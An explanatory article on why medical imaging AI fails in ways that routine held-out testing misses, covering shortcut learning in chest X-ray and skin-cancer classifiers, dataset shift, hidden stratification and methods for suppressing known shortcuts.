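# Why medical AI fails in ways that routine testing misses

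## What routine tests of medical AI measure and what they can miss

Medical artificial intelligence is software that takes in data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a photograph of a mole or hospital records, and returns a diagnosis, risk score or recommendation. Most current systems are machine-learning models. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets their rules by fitting them to past cases, often thousands, for which doctors have already recorded the answer. Before a hospital adopts such a model, the developers usually report how well it did on cases they kept out of training.

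Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, argued that a system can do well on such a test and still have serious faults that go unseen. They gave three reasons. AI systems tend to learn shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. They often do worse outside the setting where they were developed. And few reliable methods exist for explaining why a system gave a particular output. As a result, they wrote, these systems can make unpredictable errors that "might be entirely missed without proactive investigation". They proposed an algorithmic audit, a structured search for a system's errors, their causes and their consequences in a given clinical task.

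Their article, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, is a viewpoint, not an experiment. It argues that routine tests can miss errors but does not estimate how often they do. The plausibility of this claim depends mostly on how developers build the usual test.

### One dataset, split at random

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the standard procedure. Developers start with a collection of labelled images, where a label might be a diagnosis or a radiologist's outline of a tumour, and divide it into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model, the validation set to check progress during training, and the held-out test set, after training, to produce the score they publish.

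Developers normally divide cases at random between a training set and a test set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that this gives both sets the same mix of cases. The test is therefore good at catching overfitting, where a model has learned features that work on the training images but fail on new images of the same kind.

A random split does not expose a shortcut, because the pattern behind it runs through the whole collection. Suppose that, for administrative reasons, a small printed marker appears on 90% of the X-rays from patients with a disease and on 10% of those from patients without it. A model that ignores the lungs and flags every image with a marker will be right 90% of the time in training. The random split carries the same pattern into the test set, so the model scores about 90% there too. At a hospital that puts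 the marker on half of all X-rays, whatever the patient has, the same model would be right only half the time. Testing on a larger dataset from the original source would not have revealed the problem, only given a more precise estimate of the 90%. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

The researchers also built a simplified version of the problem by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task (shape, position, or a count of white pixels, since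 the moons were smaller), and no test with the original arrangement could have shown which one the network was using.

*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports a similar result with real X-rays. The researchers trained a model to detect COVID-19 and measured it by AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.96 on held-out images from the same source as the training data and 0.63 on images from a new source. Many of the earlier papers in their comparison had reported only a same-source test, and one had tested its model on the training data. The researchers suspected that some of those earlier models had picked up signs of age, because the COVID-19 patients, whose average age was over 40, differed in age from the comparison groups.

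Reusing data can also make held-out scores too high. Castro and colleagues point out that developers often go back to the same data through many rounds of improvement, so information about the test set leaks into later versions of the model.

### What the scores count

Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a condition, and a model that flags 170 of the 1,000.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
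|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of this model's alarms are false, although its sensitivity and specificity both seem good.

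All of these figures depend on a threshold. A model usually outputs a number for each patient, and the system raises an alert or calls the case positive if that number is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, measured this trade-off with a commercial tool on chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. At a threshold that gave 99.9% sensitivity for X-rays with a notable finding, the tool correctly cleared 179 of the 730 unremarkable ones. At 98.0% sensitivity it cleared 385, more than twice as many. Whether the work this could save radiologists justifies the lower sensitivity depends on what the additional missed findings are.

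AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The imagined group contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean the model ranked 81,000 of them correctly. A single number makes models easy to compare, but it does not show how a model performs at the threshold a clinic uses. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a retinal screening system that Ting and colleagues tested on ten outside datasets. The system had nearly the same AUROC in community screening in Guangdong (0.949) and in a clinic-based Mexican dataset (0.950). Its sensitivity, however, was 98.7% in Guangdong and 91.8% in the Mexican dataset, so it missed 1.3% of the patients who needed referral in the first and 8.2% in the second.

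These scores are also averages over everyone in the test set. A good average can hide poor performance in a subgroup that nobody has labelled, a problem researchers call hidden stratification.

### Five ways a clinic can differ from the dataset

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Liu and colleagues list five kinds, which Castro and colleagues had defined earlier (Glocker is an author of both papers). The definitions distinguish the patient's actual anatomy (Z), the image of it (X) and the label (Y). Each kind of shift is a change in one probability involving these variables.

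- Population shift is a change in who the patients are, P(Z), for example in their ages, diets or ethnic backgrounds. A model that outlines brain tumours may have learned mainly from older patients and then meet younger ones, whose brains differ in size and appearance.
- Annotation shift is a change in how people label the same image, P(Y|X). Two hospitals may grade a scan on slightly different scales, or one may leave the grading to senior radiologists and the other to trainees.
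- Prevalence shift is a change in how common the condition is, P(Y). In the COVID-19 imaging studies covered by *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an average of 34% of the images came from patients with the disease, probably far more than in a typical clinic. If the imagined model above kept its sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be 80% where 34% of patients had the condition and 7% where 1% did.
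- Manifestation shift is a change in what the disease does to the body, P(Z|Y). Tuberculosis typically leaves cavities in the upper lungs, but in people with advanced HIV these are often absent, and a model that learned from patients without HIV may not recognise the disease.
- Acquisition shift is a change in how the hospital makes the image, P(X|Z). Castro and colleagues give the case of a model that learned from a research scanner with a 3-tesla magnet and then goes to hospitals with conventional 1.5-tesla machines.

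Castro and colleagues suggest using the source of the label to decide which shifts to look for. If a radiologist produced the label by looking at the image, these are population shift and annotation shift. If the label came from a biopsy or another test of the disease itself, they are prevalence shift and manifestation shift. Acquisition shift can occur in either case.

In practice, several kinds of shift occur together. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) reports differences in equipment, demographics, disease frequency and season between the skin images used for development, which came from clinics in the United States, and those used as the outside test, which came from Australia and New Zealand. The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Developers can reweight their cases to correct for prevalence if they know how common the disease is at the new site, and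 they can reduce differences between scanners by standardising the images. Annotation shift may require experts to relabel some of the data. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that methods that work against acquisition shift fail against prevalence shift, so someone has to establish which of the two has occurred.

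External validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from a place or period that played no part in its development, can catch many of these problems. The International Consortium for COVID-19 Imaging AI tested its own system for reading chest CT scans on data from five institutions and reported the results in *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19 on chest CT sufficient for clinical use?* The system did significantly worse than on the internal test at marking diseased areas of lung and at grading how likely COVID-19 was, but not at tracing the outline of the lungs. Poor generalisation may therefore affect some functions of a product and not others.

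External validation can also miss shortcuts, because it exposes only those that stop working at the new site. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that neural networks could recognise a patient's sex from chest X-rays in outside data as well as in data from the source they were trained on. If men made up more of the COVID-19 cases in both datasets, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the external test.

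Checking becomes even harder once a hospital starts using the system. Castro and colleagues note that the new images arrive without confirmed labels. Nobody can compute sensitivity or AUROC without those labels, so a drop in accuracy may not show up in the figures unless somebody follows up on what happened to the patients.

### Errors, failure modes and right answers for bad reasons

Liu and colleagues define an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, including outputs that fall short of the system's expected performance and outputs that could cause harm if nobody catches them in time. A failure mode is a tendency to err repeatedly under particular conditions. For example, each fracture a model misses is an error, and the model has a failure mode if it regularly misses fractures in images from one type of scanner. The risk to the next patient on that scanner is then foreseeable.

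Test scores do not distinguish scattered errors from concentrated ones. If a model misses 20 of 100 patients who have a disease, its sensitivity is 80% whether the misses are random or all come from the same ward. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because scattered errors are hard to anticipate one by one, whereas a hospital that knows about a failure mode can route the affected patients differently or have a doctor check their cases.

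The paper also counts some correct outputs as errors. If a system correctly calls a mole malignant but was responding to ink on the skin, the paper treats the result with similar caution to a wrong diagnosis, on the grounds that a flawed process carries a high risk of future errors. The answer was right because ink and cancer happened to occur together, and the system will eventually see cases where they don't.

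This rule is sensible, but applying it requires evidence that the usual test cannot supply. The inked mole counts as a success in accuracy figures. To reclassify it, an investigator needs evidence of how the model reached its answer, and Liu and colleagues say reliable explanations are scarce. Experiments can provide some of that evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small letters that mark left and right on X-rays between images of patients with and without COVID-19, and the models' estimates changed accordingly. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease. By Liu and colleagues' definition, a fair number of those models' correct answers were probably errors.

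### Why equal accuracy can mean different mistakes

Liu and colleagues doubt that a medical AI system as accurate as a radiologist is also about as safe, because people and machines make different kinds of errors. Developers often use this comparison to defend their systems. By Liu and colleagues' figure, 60 to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, in which the reader does not see the abnormality. The abnormality may be subtle, the reader may not have searched the whole image, or finding one abnormality may have made the reader less likely to notice a second. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives ranges of 60 to 80% for perceptual errors and 20 to 40% for cognitive errors, in which the radiologist sees the abnormality but misjudges or fails to report its significance.

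An AI system can fail because of things that would hardly affect a radiologist, such as an unfamiliar scanner or the absence of a shortcut it relies on. But it does not stop searching halfway through an image or search less thoroughly after a first finding, as a radiologist might. An AI system and a radiologist with the same sensitivity can therefore miss different patients, and one may miss sicker patients than the other.

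Plesner and colleagues tested this with their Danish X-rays. Of the 1,961 images, 1,231 had a notable finding, and the radiologists' original reports had missed 158 of these, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers set the AI tool's threshold so that it also missed 158. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing which were the AI tool's. Of the AI tool's misses, 27 were critical, meaning that the grader would have phoned the referring doctor at once or done something similarly urgent, compared with 14 of the radiologists' misses. The radiologists had more harmless misses, 100 against 80, but that difference could have been due to chance.

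RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, quotes Plesner's explanation that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's clinical situation, whereas the tool does not. This explanation is likely but untested, and the grading rests on one person's judgement of a fairly small number of critical cases. To bring its critical misses down to the radiologists' level, the tool had to run at a sensitivity of 95.4%, or about 57 missed X-rays, compared with 158 for the radiologists.

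## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

By 2018 researchers had published several neural networks that read chest X-rays, usually testing them on held-out images from the same source as the training images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) said they knew of no study that had tested such a network on X-rays from other hospitals. They rebuilt CheXNet, a pneumonia detector whose developers had reported its accuracy on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it across three American hospital systems.

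The NIH Clinical Center supplied 112,120 X-rays, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care 3,807. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling probably widened the gap, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an image as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used.

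The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept a fifth of the patients at each hospital for testing. For pneumonia, they used the Indiana images only as an outside test. The table gives the AUROC of each network.

| Training images | Held-out images from the training source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
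| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both, pooled | 0.931 | none | 0.815 |

All five outside scores were lower than the matching held-out scores, but only three of the drops were statistically significant: the two between NIH and Mount Sinai, and the pooled network's at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a modest drop there.

The pooled network scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' images combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's held-out images and 0.733 on NIH's, about the same as the networks trained on a single hospital. Pooling the data hardly improved the network's ability to tell sick from healthy patients within either hospital. Most of the apparent gain came from comparisons between a patient at one hospital and a patient at the other, so the 0.931 is weaker evidence for collecting data from more hospitals than it appears.

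### How a model can score 0.79 without looking at the lungs

In a constructed example, hospital A has 340 pneumonia cases in 1,000 images and hospital B has 10 in 1,000. A model ignores everything about the patient and gives all images from A the same score and all images from B a single lower score.

The AUROC compares each of the 350 patients with pneumonia to each of the 1,650 without, which makes 577,500 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the patient with pneumonia has the higher score, 0 if that patient has the lower score, and by convention one half if the scores are equal.

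| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Number of pairs | Each pair counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 340 × 990 = 336,600 | 1 |
| Hospital A | Hospital A | 340 × 660 = 224,400 | ½ |
| Hospital B | Hospital B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | ½ |
| Hospital B | Hospital A | 10 × 660 = 6,600 | 0 |

The AUROC is therefore (336,600 + ½ × 234,300) / 577,500 = 453,750 / 577,500, or about 0.79. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

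With a threshold between the two numbers, this model would flag everyone at A and nobody at B. It would catch 340 of the 350 pneumonia cases, a pooled sensitivity of 97%, but miss all 10 cases at B.

Zech and colleagues ran the same kind of model on their own data, ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital. It scored 0.861 on the pooled test. This score is higher than in the constructed example mainly because their test set had 22,062 images from NIH and 8,388 from Mount Sinai, so a larger share of the pairs compared a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient. A model can therefore score 0.861 on this test without any medical knowledge, which makes the pooled network's 0.931 much less impressive than it first seems.

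### Whether the network could identify the hospital, and whether it did

A network can use this shortcut only if the X-ray shows which hospital it came from. To test whether it does, the researchers trained a separate network to identify the source of each image. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%).

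One clue to the hospital was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image drove a model's output, highlighted the token. Cropping it out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, the network could identify NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 squares, on average. The researchers suspected that the network was detecting subtle differences in how each site takes, processes and compresses its images.

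Training and using a model at one hospital does not remove the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images.

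These findings don't prove that a pneumonia network uses the identity of the hospital when it can, so the researchers tested this with five training collections, each containing 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every collection, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. The collections differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

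| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, pooled held-out test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the network did about as well at Indiana as on its held-out test. As the difference in prevalence grew, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. The held-out score rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so one hospital's cases being easier to recognise cannot explain the rise. The fall at Indiana is less certain, again because it is based on only 39 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest score there (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the network trained with equal prevalence (0.645 to 0.819).

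These results are good evidence that a network can score well on the usual test by learning the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that pooling data harms patients elsewhere. In the first experiment, the pooled network had the highest score of the three at Indiana, though the intervals were wide there too. The danger is that staff at another hospital will see the published score of 0.931 and expect something similar.

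### Patients who already had a chest drain

Zech and colleagues also warned about shortcuts that come from ordinary medical care and so exist in every hospital. Their example was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung can collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A network can then learn to identify pneumothorax by detecting the tube.

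Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured how much this mattered in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed the false positives and false negatives of a network that Zech had trained on the NIH images, and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. A radiologist then labelled the test images by whether a drain was visible, and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

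This is an example of hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" or "lung cancer" covers several kinds of case that differ in appearance and urgency, and the overall score mostly reflects how well the model does on the most common kinds.

Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax and 80 of them already have a drain. A model has a sensitivity of 95% for patients with a drain and 50% for patients without one. It finds 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so its overall sensitivity is 86%.

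But the 80 patients with a drain have one because a doctor has already found and treated their pneumothorax, so detecting it again does little for them. An alert could help the other 20, but the model detects the condition in only about half of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. If a hospital used this model to screen new arrivals in its emergency department, where hardly anyone would have a drain yet, the model's sensitivity would be close to 50%.

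External validation may not reveal that a model is relying on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, because other hospitals also treat the condition with drains. To find this fault, testers have to check the model's results separately for pneumothorax patients with and without drains.

Some performance gaps between subgroups matter less than the one for chest drains, and it takes clinical knowledge to tell which. In the same study, a network that classified X-rays of limbs and joints as normal or abnormal had an AUROC of 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The researchers thought the lower figure was unlikely to lead to harm, because degenerative disease is rarely an unexpected or urgent finding.

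Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can list the important kinds of case in advance and label them all in the test set, but this is slow and covers only the kinds they think of. They can also look for a pattern in the model's errors, as the radiologist did here, but a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to notice one. Or a program can cluster the images by the network's internal representation of them, and a person can then check the clusters with the most errors. When the program clustered the pneumothorax images, 17% of images in one high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. The same program failed to separate the subgroups in the limb and joint images. It may therefore help an auditor find weak subgroups, but the auditor can't use it to rule them out.

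### COVID-19 detectors trained on two separate sources

In 2020, researchers built models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and many trained them on data that made the hospital shortcut almost impossible to avoid. In one widely used collection, nearly all the positive images came from a single source, while the negative images came from other hospitals and earlier years. This is like giving hospital A in the constructed example a prevalence of 100% and hospital B a prevalence of zero. Every pair then consists of a patient at A and a patient at B, so a model that outputs only the hospital scores a perfect 1.0.

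DeGrave and colleagues found that several of these detectors seemed accurate until they were tested on images from new hospitals. To find the cues responsible, the researchers used saliency maps, manual edits and software that transforms one image into another, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, as hoped, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image.

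The detectors probably did little direct harm. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis* reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. We can learn more from these models about how researchers were building and testing medical AI at the time than about harm to patients.

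Later work suggests that careful data collection can prevent some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to test datasets using networks that act as "shortcut detectives", each for a particular image property such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, that property differs between the two groups and a diagnostic model could exploit it. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes may still contain other shortcuts, because each detective tests only one property.

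*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also recommends checking a collection for features such as patient positioning and text annotations before training a model on it.

### Whether newer image-text models still use such cues

Many newer models learn from X-rays and radiology reports together, often using CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which trains a model to match images with the text that describes them. A model might learn more about the disease from a radiologist's full report than from a single label.

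Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested one such model, MedCLIP, for the chest-drain shortcut. They left its image-reading network unchanged and trained 17 small classifiers, attached to successive layers, to recognise pneumothorax in NIH images. The last classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 for images with a drain and 0.812 for images without. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 gap in the 2019 study.

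This apparent progress may not be real, partly because the drain labels were poor. Non-experts labelled drains in the images that showed pneumothorax, and software labelled the rest. When the researchers checked five images marked as having no drain, three had one. Such errors mix images with and without drains, which can make a real gap between the two groups look smaller.

The measure may also hide the shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues divided both the healthy and the diseased images by whether they showed a drain. If they then compared diseased and healthy images only within each group, as this division suggests, a model that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap, just as the hospital-only model scores 0.5 at both hospitals.

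Pedersen and colleagues also measured MedCLIP's confidence at different layers of the network. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained with an artificial shortcut becomes overconfident in the early layers if the shortcut is noise spread over the whole image, and in the later layers if it is a small object. MedCLIP's confidence on pneumothorax images rose sharply in the later layers, which they interpret as a sign that the network was using drains. The evidence is fairly weak, because confidence also rose for pneumothorax images without a drain, as it might in a network that had learned to recognise the disease.

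Pedersen and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Sourget and colleagues, who tested six CLIP-based models, including MedCLIP, and found that they did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. At least some image-text models therefore still seem to benefit from the cue that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues identified in 2019. It is unclear how far this applies to the latest models. Pedersen's team studied the image-reading part of MedCLIP, which is a ResNet-50, an older type of network, and they suggest repeating the work on newer designs.

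The MedCLIP classifiers were also poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave did not match how often patients had the disease, and they were generally overconfident. AUROC misses this because it measures only how well a model ranks patients, but a doctor who sees "90% likely" needs that number to be roughly right.

Few researchers have tested for either problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large models trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks) to medical images. The reviewers could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them (24.5%) and found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10.

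### Training a model to ignore a known shortcut

If developers know what the shortcut is, they can try to train a model not to use it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. One task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. They chose training images so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. They tested each model on the dataset's original test images, on a balanced set in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and on a set in which the 95% pattern was reversed.

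The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training until sex no longer predicts the answer. Other methods divided the network's internal summary of each image into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the patient's sex, and penalised any statistical dependence between them. Training then minimises

classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

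where D measures the dependence and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in their choice of D, such as distance correlation, mutual information or maximum mean discrepancy. An adversarial method instead trained the network to produce a summary from which a second classifier could not recover the patient's sex.

| Training method | AUROC, original | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, reversed | Training time (minutes) |
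|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 14 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 19 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 5 |

The model trained in the ordinary way did slightly worse than chance on the reversed set. Rebalancing recovered most of the lost performance and took less time than ordinary training. The more complex methods scored little better than rebalancing, and one of them, maximum mean discrepancy, scored worse than ordinary training on the original and balanced sets.

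Müller and Berens did find a difference inside the networks when they checked whether a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from z₁, the part meant for the disease. The classifier was right 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation (chance is 50%). So a rebalanced network still carries some information about the shortcut, even if it relies on it much less.

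In these results, suppressing a shortcut improved accuracy relative to a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to rely on it. Measuring any accuracy lost through suppression requires comparing the repaired model with one trained on data without the shortcut.

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a "teacher" network on a clean fifth of the data. They added an artificial shortcut to the rest, either faint noise or a small square, that always matched the diagnosis. A "student" network then learned from the corrupted images while a penalty pushed its predictions towards the teacher's, at both its intermediate layers and its output.

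A network trained in the ordinary way on clean chest X-rays detected pneumothorax in clean images with an AUROC of 0.754. Ordinary training on the corrupted images gave 0.491 to 0.704, depending on the shortcut, while the student network reached 0.741 to 0.763. For skin lesions, the clean-data network scored 0.811 and the student 0.767 to 0.807. The student's AUROC was therefore close to the clean-data network's for chest X-rays and at most about 0.04 lower for skin lesions. On outside datasets, the students roughly matched or beat the clean-data networks.

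The repair was incomplete. Boland and colleagues also compared sensitivity between images that followed the shortcut pattern and images that broke it. When the shortcut was noise on chest X-rays, the student's sensitivity still differed by 38 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 13 for the network trained on clean data. Two established methods, GroupDRO and Just Train Twice, left gaps of about 98 points even when the noise matched the diagnosis only 95% of the time. GroupDRO concentrates on the subgroup with the worst results, and Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that a first model got wrong. The researchers did not tune either method to their data, so these results may underrate both.

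Removing a shortcut may also lower a model's score on the usual held-out test, because the shortcut improves performance on that test. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, the network trained with equal pneumonia rates scored 0.739 on its own pooled test, and the one trained with the most unequal rates scored 0.899. A developer choosing between them by that score would have picked the second network, which did worse at Indiana.

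These methods all depend on information that developers often lack. Rebalancing requires a label for the shortcut on every training image, and the teacher network requires a set of images that someone has already confirmed are free of it. That set can be small. Boland and colleagues substantially reduced bias with a teacher trained on only 5% of the data, which was 56 images in the skin task. Müller and Berens add that a model may switch to a second shortcut once training has suppressed the first.

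*Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly argues that methods for protecting subgroups mostly assume developers know the groups, whereas the failures that matter to patients do not always follow the categories in the records. The chest drains, for example, were not among the 14 disease labels in the dataset Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, so a radiologist had to mark them by eye after seeing which patients the network had missed.

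## Skin-cancer classifiers misled by surgical pen marks

Doctors can't remove a patient's chest drain just to see whether a network's output changes, so the researchers who studied drains had to compare different patients. Skin is easier to experiment on because a doctor can photograph a mole, draw next to it with a surgical pen and photograph it again.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested a classifier for melanoma, the deadliest common form of skin cancer, that already had European approval as a medical device. It had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a magnifying instrument that shows the deeper layers of the skin.

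The study covered 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless moles and 23 melanomas. The researchers photographed each lesion with and without marks in gentian violet, a dye used in surgical skin markers. They also cropped images tightly around the lesion to remove the ink. The false alarms in the table are calculated from the specificity.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUROC |
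|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The classifier misclassified more than half of the harmless moles as melanoma when there was ink on the skin. The sample was small, but the 95% confidence intervals for specificity are far apart, at 36.7% to 55.2% with ink and 76.0% to 89.8% without it. The change in sensitivity comes from a single melanoma, so it means little.

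The AUROC fell much less than the specificity, because most melanomas still ranked above most moles after the ink raised the classifier's scores. But the threshold for a positive result did not change, and 41 more moles scored above it.

The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than even the unmarked ones, so removing the ink can't fully explain the improvement. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and changes how much of the frame the lesion fills. Either the skin or the lesion's size in the frame may also have been raising the scores of harmless moles, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

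### Why the usual test would reward the ink

Doctors tend to mark lesions they already suspect and plan to remove, so ink probably appears more often in photographs of melanomas than of harmless moles. Winkler and colleagues suggested that the classifier had learned to associate ink with melanoma from such training images. This is plausible, but their experiment measured the classifier's behaviour, not the contents of its training set.

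The same bias could arise among melanomas. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* studied a network for telling deeper melanomas from those confined to the top layer of skin. The study's data included photographs with surgical marks. The paper describes the marks as probably less of a problem in this case, since every lesion needed removal, but acknowledges a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the more suspicious ones.

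A held-out test from the same clinics would hide the problem. Suppose that 90% of melanomas and 5% of moles at those clinics have ink beside them, and that the classifier has the same error rates on marked and unmarked lesions as in the 2019 study. Its specificity on the test would be

0.95 × 84.1% + 0.05 × 45.8% = 82.2%,

and its sensitivity would be 99.6%. Neither figure would worry anyone. The ink would probably even improve the AUROC, because it would raise the scores of most melanomas and very few moles. But at a clinic where staff mark every lesion before photographing it, the same classifier would have a specificity of 45.8%.

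The direct harm from this fault is mostly unnecessary referrals and biopsies, which are less serious than missed cancers. The fault also makes the classifier less useful as a second opinion. If a doctor marks a mole because it looks suspicious and then consults the classifier, a positive result may partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. Winkler and colleagues recommended a simple remedy, which is to keep ink out of any photograph intended for a classifier.

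### What a paired test can establish

An investigator could instead have compared the classifier's scores on marked and unmarked moles from a hospital's archive. The marked moles would probably have scored higher, but they would also have looked more suspicious, since a doctor had chosen to mark them. The investigator could not have told how much of the difference was due to the ink rather than the mole's appearance.

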